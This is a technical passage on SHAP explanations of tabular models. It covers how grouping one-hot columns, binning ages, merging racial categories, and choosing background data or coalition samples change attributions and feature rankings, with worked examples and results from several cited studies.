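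In the job example, grouping A1 and A2 gives A and B 1/2 each, whether the model requires both columns or accepts either. The explainer never builds a row in which A1 and A2 disagree, so the model's behaviour on such rows no longer affects the shares. Adding the separate shares of A1 and A2 instead gives A 2/3 or 1/3, depending on which rule the model uses.

Grouping the columns of an encoded category gives them exactly the share that the original feature would have had. Amoukou and colleagues prove this for conditional SHAP with dummy columns. As with recoding one column, this holds because knowing all the dummy columns is equivalent to knowing the category, and the number of players is the same as before encoding. Grouping also works for marginal SHAP if the explainer copies the columns together. Patel's solution of placing the encoding inside the model has the same effect, since the explainer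 then receives a single occupation column.

All encoded features have to be grouped at the same time. If A and B each occupy two columns and the model requires all four, grouping only A gives A a share of 1/3, since it is then one of three required players. Grouping only B gives B 1/3. These shares add up to 2/3 instead of 1 because they come from different games.

Amoukou and colleagues measured how much summing the shares of a category's encoded columns can distort the result. Their model had three numerical features whose coefficients depended on a three-level category. In their example row, the category's summed share changed sign between one-hot and dummy encoding, and the shares of the numerical features also changed. The errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new rows.

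Amoukou and colleagues also trained a random forest on four categorical features from census data. For 10% of 5,000 people, the ranking of the features depended on whether they summed the SHAP values of each feature's columns or treated the columns as a group. Education seemed important when they summed the values but not when they grouped the columns. The 10% comes from one model with only four features, and they note that it could be higher or lower on other data.

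Jullum and colleagues prove that, for conditional SHAP, summing the values of a group's features gives the same result as treating the group as a single feature if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of each other. Each group's share is then its own function's output minus that function's average. For marginal SHAP, the first condition is enough, because a feature in one group never affects the expected output of another group's function.

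Jullum and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail, using ten Gaussian features split into three or five groups. In linear models, the gap between the two methods grew with the correlation between features. Strong correlation within groups had little effect on the gap as long as the correlation between groups was low.

The paper also reports a large gap between the two methods for independent features in a non-linear model with pairwise interactions between groups. The methods themselves can't produce this gap. When two independent features from different groups interact, the other features in their groups add nothing to that interaction, so both methods divide it the same way. The methods can disagree about independent features only when at least three features interact, such as A1, A2 and B. Simulation error may explain the gap, since each expectation was an average of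 only 1,000 random draws.

### Groups of correlated features

Grouping can also help with separate features that are strongly correlated, such as height and weight. The two equally accurate models, with coefficients $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$, rank the features in opposite orders at the row $(1, 1)$, but the group's share is 2 in both. At $(1, 0.8)$, the group's shares are 1.9 and 1.7, which differ only as much as the models' predictions do.

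Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the groups are independent of one another, marginal and conditional SHAP give identical group shares, and for two models $f$ and $f'$ these shares satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi_{G_i}(f) - \phi_{G_i}(f'))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - f'(X))^2\bigr].$$

When groups of features are independent, a hybrid row made from whole groups has the same distribution as a real row. The explainer therefore no longer runs the model on combinations that never occur, where models with similar predictions on real rows can differ. As a result, small differences in predictions can produce only small differences in group shares.

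Adding up individual shares doesn't always give this guarantee. Miroshnikov and colleagues use the model $f(x) = x_2x_3$, where all three features have mean 0, $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. If the features are Gaussian and the correlation is 0.9, the summed conditional shares at $(1, 1, 1)$ are 0.35 for the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.65 for $x_3$. The marginal shares are 0.5 for the pair and 0.5 for $x_3$. Treating the pair as one player gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both kinds of SHAP.

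The guarantee applies only to models with similar predictions, and two equally accurate models can make different predictions for many individuals. Groups in real data are also seldom independent. In the mortgage data that Aas and colleagues studied, marginal and conditional SHAP gave different attributions even for groups of related features. Grouping still has an advantage over averaging SHAP values from several trained models, because it explains the model used to make decisions.

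### Owen values and nested groups

A group share doesn't show how much each member contributed. The Owen value, another division rule from cooperative game theory, gives each feature its own share. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a feature adds over many orderings of the features, but it uses only orderings that keep each group's members together.

With A1 and A2 in one group and B in another, four orders remain. B comes last in two of them, and each job column comes last in one. If the model requires both job columns, the Owen values for A1, A2 and B are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. They are the same if either column is enough. If the model uses only A1, they are 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

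The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's share, while their ordinary SHAP values may not. An analyst who groups one-hot columns can therefore add up their Owen values to get the right total for the original categorical feature.

The two-step Shapley value also has this property. It first divides the value the group produces on its own, then splits the rest of the group's share equally among its features. In the case where the model uses only A1, A1 and A2 get 1/4 each because neither produces any value without B. This rule takes less computation than the Owen value, but it gives credit to a column that the model doesn't use.

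Owen values do not stabilize how a group's share is divided among its features. For the linear model $10x_1 - 9x_2$ with two identical columns and means of 0, the marginal Owen values at $(1, 1)$ are still 10 and −9, although the group's share is 1. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that a similar guarantee holds for an individual feature if the groups are independent and the feature is either alone in its group or in a group whose features are all independent of one another.

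Groups can also be nested. Height and weight might form a group for body size, which joins blood pressure in a larger group for physical health. The same approach divides the credit between the large groups first and then within them, level by level. A reader can stop at the level where the features are no longer strongly dependent.

### Choosing the groups

The columns of a one-hot encoding form an obvious group, but deciding how to group other related features usually requires judgement. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard and recommend comparing several groupings.

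The groups that automatic grouping produces depend on how it measures dependence between features. Miroshnikov and colleagues generated seven variables in three independent groups, with some variables linked by curves such as a parabola or a circle. Clustering by ordinary correlation missed most of these links and produced six groups. Clustering by the maximal information coefficient, which also detects non-linear relationships, recovered the three correct groups. Another advantage of this coefficient is that it stays the same when income is replaced with log income. Both methods still require a threshold for how dependent two features must be to be grouped together.

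Grouping features can also change the shares of features outside the group. If a prediction requires A1, A2 and B, B's share is 1/3 when all three are separate and 1/2 when A1 and A2 are grouped. Someone who wanted B to look less important could keep A1 and A2 separate. A report of group shares should therefore state how the groups were chosen, and preferably who chose them before seeing the results.

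Grouping also hides differences between the members. If two features in a group have shares of +5 and −5, the group's share may appear as zero. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues put income, gender, marital status, distance to work and the number of children who drive into one group called "personal information". For a single mother of four, this group raised the predicted probability of a claim more than any other. They attribute the increase to her long commute and her two young drivers, but the group share would be the same if the model had responded instead to her gender or to her being a single parent.

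## Experiments on binning numbers and merging categories

Two studies measured how binning people's ages changes their SHAP explanations. Hwang, Bell and colleagues found that age could move by as many as 20 places in a person's feature ranking, whereas Patel found that age's SHAP value changed but the ranking hardly did. The results are compatible because the studies ranked different things and summarised them differently, but part of the difference remains unexplained.

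### Binning age and retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues used two datasets from the American Community Survey, both covering Virginia in 2018. ACS Income has 46,144 people and eight features, five of them categorical, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 people and 16 features, 13 of them categorical, and the task is to predict whether someone has public health insurance. Hwang and colleagues one-hot encoded the categorical features, trained XGBoost models and tuned them for accuracy.

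They compared equal-width age bins, which each cover the same number of years, with equal-count bins, which each hold about the same number of people. In the main experiments, they binned age in both the training data and the rows they explained, and trained a new model for every version. In other experiments, they trained one model on exact ages and changed only the ages that the explainer received.

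When models were retrained on ACS Income with age split into five or ten bins, age rose in some people's SHAP rankings and fell in others', sometimes by 20 places. Where age had originally ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Rankings were most volatile for people in the third equal-width age bin.

As the number of bins increased, age's average SHAP value and average rank both rose, and age became the top feature for many more people. The paper contradicts itself on whether age's average SHAP value also rose among the people whose top feature was age.

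A simple example shows why more bins can increase the importance of age. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the chance of a high income rises steadily from zero at 20 to 60% at 50, then falls back to zero at 80. If age is the only feature, a model trained on bins can at best predict the average for each bin:

| Age bins | Predictions | Global importance of age |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30%, 30% | 0 points |
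| 3 | 20%, 50%, 20% | 13.3 points |
| 4 | 15%, 45%, 45%, 15% | 15 points |
| Exact age | 0% to 60% | 15 points |

With two bins, the effects for younger and older people within each bin cancel out, so the model learns nothing from age. SHAP correctly assigns age zero attribution because this model doesn't use it. A feature's lower share of attribution after retraining on coarse bins can therefore accurately describe a different model.

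The 20-place shifts also depend on how the ranking counts features. ACS Income has only eight features, so a feature can move by at most seven places in a ranking of whole features. A shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists one-hot columns separately. Suppose age has a share of 0.030 and 20 one-hot columns have shares between 0.011 and 0.029. If binning reduces age's share to 0.010, age drops 20 places, although its share fell by only 0.02. Many of the columns that overtake it may also belong to the same feature.

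### One model, two versions of a person's age

The best-known example from the paper involves no retraining. For one person in ACS Income, age ranked first with a SHAP value of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then divided the age range into 12 equal-width bins and replaced each age with the median age of its bin. With the same model and explainer, age's value fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first value as −0.59, so the change in rank is more certain than the change in size.)

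These values appear to be log-odds, since Hwang and colleagues predict the positive class whenever an explanation's values add up to more than zero. If so, age changed the odds by a factor of 2.7 before binning and 1.4 afterwards.

If ages run from 17 to 94, each of the 12 bins in this example covers only about six and a half years, so binning changed this person's age by no more than that. The model's predictions may change steeply near this person's age, as they could for someone at the start of a career. Another example, from ACS Public Coverage, fits this explanation. Age was important for a 22-year-old, but its share became negligible after binning.

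As in the example of Ann's loan application, the explanations after binning describe predictions for the binned ages, not the real ones.

### Merging racial categories

Hwang and colleagues tried several ways of merging four racial categories (White, Black, Asian and Other). They measured the importance of race as a whole by adding up the SHAP values of its one-hot columns.

Keeping one category, merging the rest and retraining the model lowered the average SHAP value of race in every version. Keeping only White separate lowered the average slightly, but far fewer people had race as their top feature. Keeping only Asian separate lowered both measures considerably, but among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average SHAP value was higher than with all four categories. The average over everyone can therefore fall while race becomes more important in some people's explanations.

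With the model held fixed, merging White with Black and Asian with Other moved race far down the feature importance ranking in both datasets. In ACS Public Coverage, its importance fell almost to zero. For at least 98% of people, the SHAP values after merging still added up to a score that gave the original predicted class, so checking predictions would have revealed little.

Why does merging have such a large effect? Suppose 70% of people are White, 20% are Black and 10% belong to other groups, and a model adds 10 points to the scores of White people only. The average is 7 points, so race has a share of +3 for a White person and −7 for everyone else. Now merge White and Black into one category:

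| Version | White | Black | Others | Global importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original categories | +3 | −7 | −7 | 4.2 |
| Merged, model retrained | +0.8 | +0.8 | −7 | 1.4 |
| Merged, model fixed, category coded as White | +1 | +1 | −9 | 1.8 |

The merged category includes 90% of people, so replacing a member's race with that of a random background row usually changes nothing. Race therefore gets a small share of the attribution.

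If no other column reveals race, the retrained model gives White and Black people the same score, so the small shares for race describe it correctly. If another column does reveal race, the model can recover part of the difference from that column, and credit moves there from race. The fixed model still scores Black people 10 points lower when it makes real decisions, yet their explanations show race as a small advantage. Someone could deliberately choose such an encoding to make a sensitive feature look unimportant.

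### A frozen forest with a noise floor

Patel tested binning on UCI Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. He trained a random forest of 200 trees on 32,561 people, froze it, and later checked that its splits and leaf values hadn't changed. Because the one-hot encoding was part of the model, SHAP ranked 12 whole features rather than their separate one-hot columns.

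The experiment used 120 people from the test set and binned age in six ways, with three, five or ten bins of either equal width or equal count. The midpoint of each bin replaced the ages in it. With three equal-width bins, for example, every age below about 41 became 29.2. Both three-bin encodings changed ages by 6.4 years on average.

Patel used KernelSHAP, which gives slightly different values each time it samples coalitions. To measure this noise, he computed SHAP values for the original rows with three different seeds and compared the runs. Age's SHAP value typically changed by 0.036 percentage points of predicted probability between two runs. The table compares that change with the effect of binning. All the changes are medians over the 120 people, and a change counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes caused by a new seed.

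| Age bins | Change in age's share (points) | Multiple of noise floor | Spearman correlation of rankings | Predicted class changed | Large change in age's share, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 2.15 | 59 | 0.979 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 0.33 | 9.1 | 0.993 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.12 | 3.4 | 1.000 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal count | 0.62 | 17 | 0.993 | 1.7% | 90% |
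| 5, equal count | 0.36 | 9.9 | 0.993 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal count | 0.09 | 2.4 | 1.000 | 0.8% | 45% |

Sampling noise cannot explain these changes. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so both runs sampled the same coalitions, and the results were almost identical across the three seeds.

But a change can be a large multiple of the noise floor and still be small. The floor is low because KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 of the 4,096 possible coalitions. With ten equal-count bins, the change was 2.4 times the floor but less than a tenth of a percentage point, which few readers would care about. The change of 2.15 points with three equal-width bins is more serious. It equals about 5% of the combined size of all 12 shares, and Patel considers a change of that size enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking.

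Binning barely affected the forest's predictions. The class changes in the table represent one to seven of the 120 people, and the median change in predicted probability was at most 0.52 points. On the full test set, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the model separates the two classes, was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.909 with binned ages.

Age's share can change so much more than the prediction because binning also changes the background. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.02 and a background of people aged 30, 40 and 50, a 30-year-old's share for age was −0.20. If binning changes the 40 to 30 and leaves the other ages alone, the 30-year-old's prediction stays the same, but the average background age falls to 36.7. The 30-year-old is now closer to the average, so the share shrinks to −0.13.

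The value used to represent each bin also had some effect. When Patel replaced the midpoints of five equal-width bins with the median age in each bin, the change in age's share of the total grew from 0.9% to 1.2%.

### Why the ranking barely moved

A feature's rank changes only when its share crosses another feature's share. If age contributes 6 points and the features ranked directly above and below it contribute 10 and 3, a 2-point change in age's contribution in either direction does not change the order.

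The Spearman correlations in Patel's table are easier to interpret as the number of places features move. With 12 features, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.993, and moving one feature past two others gives 0.979. This fits Patel's finding that age typically moved by one or two places with three equal-width bins and kept its place in the other five conditions.

The Spearman correlation would be high even for the example by Hwang and colleagues. If age fell from first to fifth place among 12 features and the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.93, but a reader who wanted to know the main reason for a decision would get a different answer.

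In Patel's experiment, the median overlaps of the top one, top three and top five features were all 1 in every condition. These medians don't prove his conclusion that the top of the ranking never moves, because nearly half of the people could have had a different top three without lowering the median. With three equal-width bins, age changed rank for 80% of people, but Patel doesn't report separate results for those whose top feature was age.

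His results do show that a stable feature ranking does not guarantee stable SHAP values. Binning would usually have left a list of the main features unchanged, but at least with three bins, it would often have noticeably changed the number used to tell an applicant how much their age had counted.

### The comparison with LIME

Patel repeated the experiment with LIME, another method for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a row, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

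By default, LIME sorts every numerical feature into four bins. Patel turned this off so that the explanations of exact ages would not use binned ages. LIME coefficients are slopes and SHAP values are amounts of probability, so to compare them he divided each coefficient or SHAP value by the sum of the absolute values in its explanation.

SHAP responded more strongly than LIME to binning in all six conditions, by a factor of 3 to 14. But LIME's spread from run to run was 2.5 to 4.6 times that of SHAP. In the original units, binning changed LIME's coefficient for age by more than LIME's noise floor in only two conditions, both with three bins. Two LIME runs on the same unchanged row had a median rank correlation of 0.944. The correlation between LIME runs before and after binning was higher than this in every condition when both runs used the same random copies.

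Patel gives three possible reasons for SHAP's stronger response and doesn't choose between them. One is that SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in that difference must appear in some feature's SHAP value, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its linear model. In support of this, people whose predictions changed more tended to have larger changes in age's SHAP value (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76), while the correlation for LIME was about 0.1.

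Another possibility is that LIME smooths over the bins. Binning turns a sloping line into a staircase, but a straight line fitted across several steps has much the same slope as the original line. Patel suggests testing this by restricting LIME to copies that lie within a single bin. If smoothing is the cause, LIME should then respond to binning.

The third possibility, that LIME's noise hides an effect as large as SHAP's, is the least likely of the three. LIME used the same random copies before and after binning, so most of its noise should cancel out in the comparison, and any appreciable effect should have been visible. With ten equal-width bins, LIME's coefficient changed by only 6% of the noise floor.

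These results do not make LIME the better choice for binned data. As Patel points out, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. The fit of LIME's linear model to the forest's predictions also did not indicate how stable the explanations were. The median fit was practically the same in all conditions, including the one where the coefficient for age changed most.

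### What separates the two studies

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Hwang and colleagues | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Virginia, 2018 | United States, 1994 |
| Model | XGBoost | Random forest |
| Training after binning | New model for the 20-place shifts, fixed model for the fall from first to fifth | Fixed model, with one retrained contrast |
| Ranked items | At least 21, so including one-hot columns | 12 whole features |
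| Main result | Largest shifts, and drops where age had ranked first | Medians over 120 people |
| Scale of SHAP values | Apparently log-odds | Probability |

Part of the disagreement about ranks comes from the number of features ranked. Patel had only 12, so age could not have moved 20 places, whatever the model or the bins. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* also reports attributions for whole features. Re-ranking Hwang and colleagues' original SHAP results by whole features would show how much of the 20-place range remains. The result would also depend on how the columns were combined, as Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) showed with census data in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*.

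The choice of people and statistic explains another part of the difference. Hwang and colleagues plot the frequencies of rank shifts on a logarithmic scale, which keeps rare, extreme shifts visible, whereas the median does not reflect them. In the group for whom age had ranked first, age could only stay in place or fall. This group probably also includes many people of unusual ages, whose shares shrink most when a bin places them among more typical people. A typical drop of three to five places in this group is therefore compatible with a median shift of zero or one in the whole population.

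The effect of retraining is harder to determine, because equally accurate models can rank features differently even with the same encoding. To measure the effect of binning, an experiment would have to compare it with the effect of retraining on exact ages. Hwang and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so retraining alone may explain some of the shifts they found.

Patel's comparison with a retrained forest has the same weakness. He trained a second forest on ages in equal-count bins and explained its predictions for 60 people. The median change in age's share of the total was 2.0%, about twice as large as with the frozen forest and five equal-count bins. The second forest was almost as accurate as the first, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.913. Since he trained only one forest on each version of the data, the doubling could reflect the new bins, chance differences between forests,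 or both. Patel treats the result as a contrast, not as a measure of how much of the effect comes from retraining.

The effect of the model type is also unknown, because neither study trained both XGBoost and a random forest on the same data. A forest averages many trees, which tends to smooth out abrupt changes in its predictions. Boosted trees may respond more steeply to age, in which case the same bins would change their SHAP values more. That might explain why 12 narrow bins had a large effect on one person in ACS Income, while 10 wider bins had almost none on the typical person in UCI Adult. However, the person in ACS Income may just have been unusual.

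An experiment could separate these influences by training several XGBoost models and several forests on exact ages, training several of each on binned ages, and ranking whole features for the same people with every model. The spread in rankings among the models trained on exact ages would give a baseline for how much retraining alone changes them, as repeated seeds did for the noise in KernelSHAP.

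### Other encodings

Kopp, Maudet and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding Matters*, isolated the effect of encoding on what a model learns. They trained small neural networks and changed only how they converted categorical variables to numbers. They compared one-hot encoding; ordinal encoding, which numbers the categories either at random or by their relation to the outcome; and target encoding, which replaces each category with the average outcome of its members in the training data.

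In one artificial dataset, two variables with eight categories each were identical and had the same relation to the outcome, so any difference in how much the network relied on them could only come from the encoding. Kopp and colleagues measured reliance by shuffling a variable's values and averaging the absolute change in the predicted probability. When the two variables were encoded differently, the network relied on them unequally. Mixed encodings also affected reliance in two other artificial datasets and five real ones. The effect exceeded the experiments' margin of error in every case, but it was weaker in the real data. Networks usually relied most on one-hot encoded variables.

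This measure of reliance is closely related to SHAP. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, the average change from shuffling a feature is between one and two times its global importance under marginal SHAP. A sufficiently large change in reliance would therefore also appear in SHAP values. The effects may differ in size in ordinary models, because Kopp and colleagues trained each network on only 50 examples per class to make the effects of encoding stronger.

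Target encoding can also merge categories unintentionally. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two yes/no features is "yes", and all four combinations are equally common. Every category then has an average outcome of 1/2, so target encoding gives them all the same number. The two features together determine the outcome, but after encoding the network can't use either of them, and SHAP would assign zero to both. Kopp and colleagues included an eight-category version of this problem to show how target encoding fails.

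Binning can also make conditional SHAP values easier to estimate. Amoukou and colleagues sort numerical features into ten equal-count bins for this purpose, since many training rows share an age band but few share an exact age and income. They argue that binning can also make explanations more stable. Patel found only small changes with ten bins, which suggests that binning may not distort attributions much, though he tested only marginal SHAP and a single feature.

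Missing values need an encoding too. *ITU-DESC* (2026) presents a 38-feature dementia risk model based on UK Biobank data. The main version fills each gap with a random value, which hides the fact that a measurement was missing. The researchers also refitted the model and let the boosted-tree software CatBoost handle the gaps, so the model could learn from which measurements were missing. The same six features, including age and genetic risk, had the highest global importance in both versions. Most other changes were small and in the middle of the ranking, but the length of time a person had used a mobile phone fell from 25th to 34th place. Refitting alone can reorder features of similar importance, so the treatment of missing values may not be the only cause of that fall.

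## Variation from background data and sampling

SHAP values can differ between two runs even when the model, the row and the encoding stay the same. In each run, an explainer such as KernelSHAP may randomly sample both the rows it uses as background data and the coalitions it evaluates. More computation reduces the error from both, but it doesn't help when two analysts choose different kinds of background, such as all customers or only non-smokers, because they are estimating different quantities.

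### Drawing the background rows

Because Shapley values are linear, the marginal SHAP values for a background of $K$ rows are the average of the values obtained with each row as the only reference. In the medical-cost example, the smoker over 60 has SHAP values of €800 for age and €1,200 for smoking when the reference is a younger non-smoker, but €1,200 for age and €0 for smoking when the reference is a younger smoker.

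Suppose everyone in the full dataset is younger and 70% are non-smokers. With the full dataset as background, age gets 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 1,200 = €920 and smoking gets 0.7 × 1,200 = €840. A random sample used as background will have a slightly higher or lower proportion of non-smokers, and smoking ranks above age if that proportion exceeds 75%.

| Background rows | Standard error of smoking's share | Chance that smoking ranks first |
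|---|---|---|
| 10 | €174 | 38% |
| 100 | €55 | 11% |
| 1,600 | €14 | below 0.001% |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a random sample of 100 points has a relative error of 10%, and one of 10,000 points has a relative error of 1%.

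All these random backgrounds estimate the same two values, €920 and €840. A background of non-smokers makes a different comparison and gives €800 and €1,200, however many rows it contains.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured the effect using hospital data. They trained a neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die, then drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows. Between the smallest and largest size, the variance of the SHAP values fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 271 to 24 for systolic blood pressure, close to the tenfold drop that theory predicts.

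The ranking by global importance still changed between runs at 1,000 rows. Yuan and colleagues split the ranking into quarters and compared the features in each quarter across runs. The average Jaccard similarity rose only from 0.87 to 0.92. The two middle quarters were the least stable, so the researchers conclude that SHAP ranks moderately important features less reliably. Their measure exaggerates this pattern, because a feature can leave a middle quarter by rising or falling but can leave the top quarter only by falling.

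### Sampling the coalitions

KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition if its budget allows, as *RelShap* describes, and otherwise samples them. The default budget for $M$ features, $2M + 2048$, covers every coalition for up to 11 features, so two runs with the same background data give the same attributions. Patel's binning study had 12 features and a smaller budget, so it needed a noise floor.

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, explain how KernelSHAP samples coalitions for wider tables. They group coalitions into layers, where layer $i$ contains those with exactly $i$ features known or exactly $i$ missing. KernelSHAP starts with layer 1, whose coalitions have the largest weights, then moves to layer 2 and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it evaluates all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It draws the other 960 at random from the remaining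 32,526, so two runs share few of these. On one row of a dry bean dataset, three runs that each reported four features didn't all select the same four.

Coalition sampling error disappears when every coalition is evaluated, but each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Computation grows only linearly with the number of background rows.

### Five runs of the same explanation

In the revised version of *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations vary in practice. They call it explanation multiplicity when the same method gives substantially different explanations for the same row across reruns of the pipeline.

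The study used four main datasets and five model classes: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a standard neural network (a multilayer perceptron) and FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the transformer architecture to tables. Each explanation used 100 background rows. Five runs per explained row gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. One seed controlled training and model selection, and another controlled the choice of background, so either could vary while the other stayed fixed.

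Hwang and colleagues judged whether a difference was large by comparing it with randomized baselines. For rankings, they generated pairs of random variations on a shared ranking. Each pair of features reversed from the shared order multiplied a variation's probability by 0.3 to 0.5. For Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of SHAP values, they twice divided a total of 0.4 among the features at random and took the typical distance between the two results. They repeated this for a range of settings and used the lowest value as the threshold.

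The results for FT-Transformer, with the model fixed and random backgrounds, were:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Top three above baseline | Euclidean distance above baseline | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 0% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | 0% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 0% | 42.9% |

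The percentages refer to pairs of runs, and the zeros are rounded. On Give Me Some Credit, which concerns serious late payment, the leading feature changed at least once over the five runs for 68% of people. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature seldom changed, so most of the changes in the top three were in second or third place.

Feature rankings generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for confident predictions (below 0.1 or above 0.9). On Give Me Some Credit, however, rankings for several model classes were at least as unstable for the confident predictions.

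### Near ties and the two baselines

Half of the comparisons can exceed one baseline while almost none exceed the other because small changes in the features' shares can change their order. For example, if two features have shares of 0.012 and 0.011 in one run and swap values in the next, their order changes, but the Euclidean distance between the explanations is only 0.0014. The formula and settings that Hwang and colleagues give produce a Euclidean threshold of 0.125 for ten features, almost 90 times that distance.

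Small shares are probably common on Give Me Some Credit, because only 6.7% of the people in it have the outcome that the model predicts. If a person's ten shares have a combined size of 0.06 in both runs, the distance between the runs can't exceed 0.12, which is below the threshold, even if every share changes sign. The results with a smaller background of 25 rows fit this explanation. Up to 32% of comparisons on ACS Income exceeded the Euclidean threshold, but none did on Give Me Some Credit.

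The top-three threshold is much easier to exceed. Replacing just one of the three features exceeds it, with a Jaccard distance of 0.5. The percentages in the table therefore count every pair of runs with different top-three sets, including those where two almost equal features swapped third and fourth place. The contrast between 49% and 0% comes partly from near ties and partly from the difference in strictness between the two thresholds. Hwang and colleagues say their results are consistent with near ties, but they didn't measure the gaps between features with neighbouring ranks in individual explanations.

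The 42.9% figure doesn't depend on a threshold, and it matters to anyone who reports a single main reason for a decision. If the two leading features are nearly equal, however, it is better to report both.

### Model seeds and explainer seeds

Retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, though not for every model. Redrawing the background had the greater effect on the two larger datasets, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. Dataset size may explain this difference, because more training data tends to make retrained models more alike, while the error from using 100 background rows stays about the same. But four datasets can't establish this, since they also differ in their features and outcomes.

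Hwang and colleagues caution that the explainer seed doesn't control how KernelSHAP samples coalitions, so they don't attribute all of the explainer's variation to the background. Among the four datasets, KernelSHAP's sampling could add variation only on German Credit. The other three have at most ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate every coalition.

### Larger backgrounds, conditional SHAP and wider tables

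In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues varied the background data from 25 to 1,600 rows. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 49% of comparisons were above the top-three baseline with 100 rows, and 19% were with 1,600. The typical error should have fallen to a quarter of its size between 100 and 1,600 rows, so disagreement about ranks shrank more slowly than the error.

With all 313 training rows of the Diabetes data as background, disagreement fell to practically zero. On German Credit, with all 790 training rows as background, 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks still exceeded the top-three baseline. These runs all used the same background, so the remaining variation presumably came from coalition sampling. The explainer evaluated only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions.

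Conditional SHAP rankings also vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues estimated conditional values for 79 people in the Diabetes data, using decision trees to model the missing features and 1,000 random samples. Averaged over two neural networks, 83.9% of pairs of runs had identical top three features, compared with 77.0% for marginal SHAP with 100 background rows. The top feature differed in 5% to 6% of pairs for conditional SHAP and in 7% to 9% for marginal SHAP. Because the two methods used different amounts of sampling, the comparison doesn't show that conditioning itself makes rankings more stable.

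Instability was much greater on a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, where each explanation kept only ten. The leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs, and the top three differed in 78% to 84%. These figures combine the noise from sampling background rows and from sampling coalitions, and 1,024 coalitions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

### K-means backgrounds

K-means clustering summarizes a dataset by grouping similar rows and replacing each group with its average. Because it uses the whole dataset, it produces almost the same averages each time, so the SHAP values hardly change between runs. But a model's output for an average row can differ from its average output for the real rows.

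For example, suppose a model returns 1 for anyone who has missed a payment and 0 for everyone else. A cluster contains four customers with 0, 0, 0 and 4 missed payments, so the model's average output for them is 0.25. But their average number of missed payments is 1, and the model returns 1 for that input. This discrepancy recurs in every run with this cluster.

In a linear model, the discrepancy disappears, apart from rounding, if the explainer weights each cluster by its size, as KernelSHAP does. Permutation SHAP, an estimator that samples orders of features, gives every cluster equal weight in the implementation that Hwang and colleagues used, so a cluster of three unusual customers counts as much as one of 3,000 typical customers.

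On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation with one that used all 36,000 training rows as background. For decision trees, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means backgrounds and 6% with random ones. For the other model classes, they differed in at least 78% of the K-means comparisons. The figures for neural networks are less reliable because the predictions implied by the sampled and full-background explanations sometimes differed, by as much as 0.22.

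These discrepancies are errors if the analyst wants to compare a person with the real population, and repeated runs can agree despite them. Using more clusters brings the summary closer to the full data. An analyst could instead choose the cluster averages as the reference, but should then describe the SHAP values as a comparison with those averages.

### Reducing the noise

Several methods make SHAP values or rankings more repeatable, but none removes the effects of correlation on the model or on the value function. If a model happens to rely on height instead of weight, a perfectly repeatable explanation will still reflect that reliance, and marginal and conditional SHAP will still give different attributions.

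The simplest remedy is to use as many background rows as computing time allows. Choosing the rows more carefully can also help. Baniecki and colleagues propose *compress then explain*, which selects a small set of rows whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. In tests on five datasets, it reduced the error in SHAP values by 21% to 45% compared with random backgrounds of the same size. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second.

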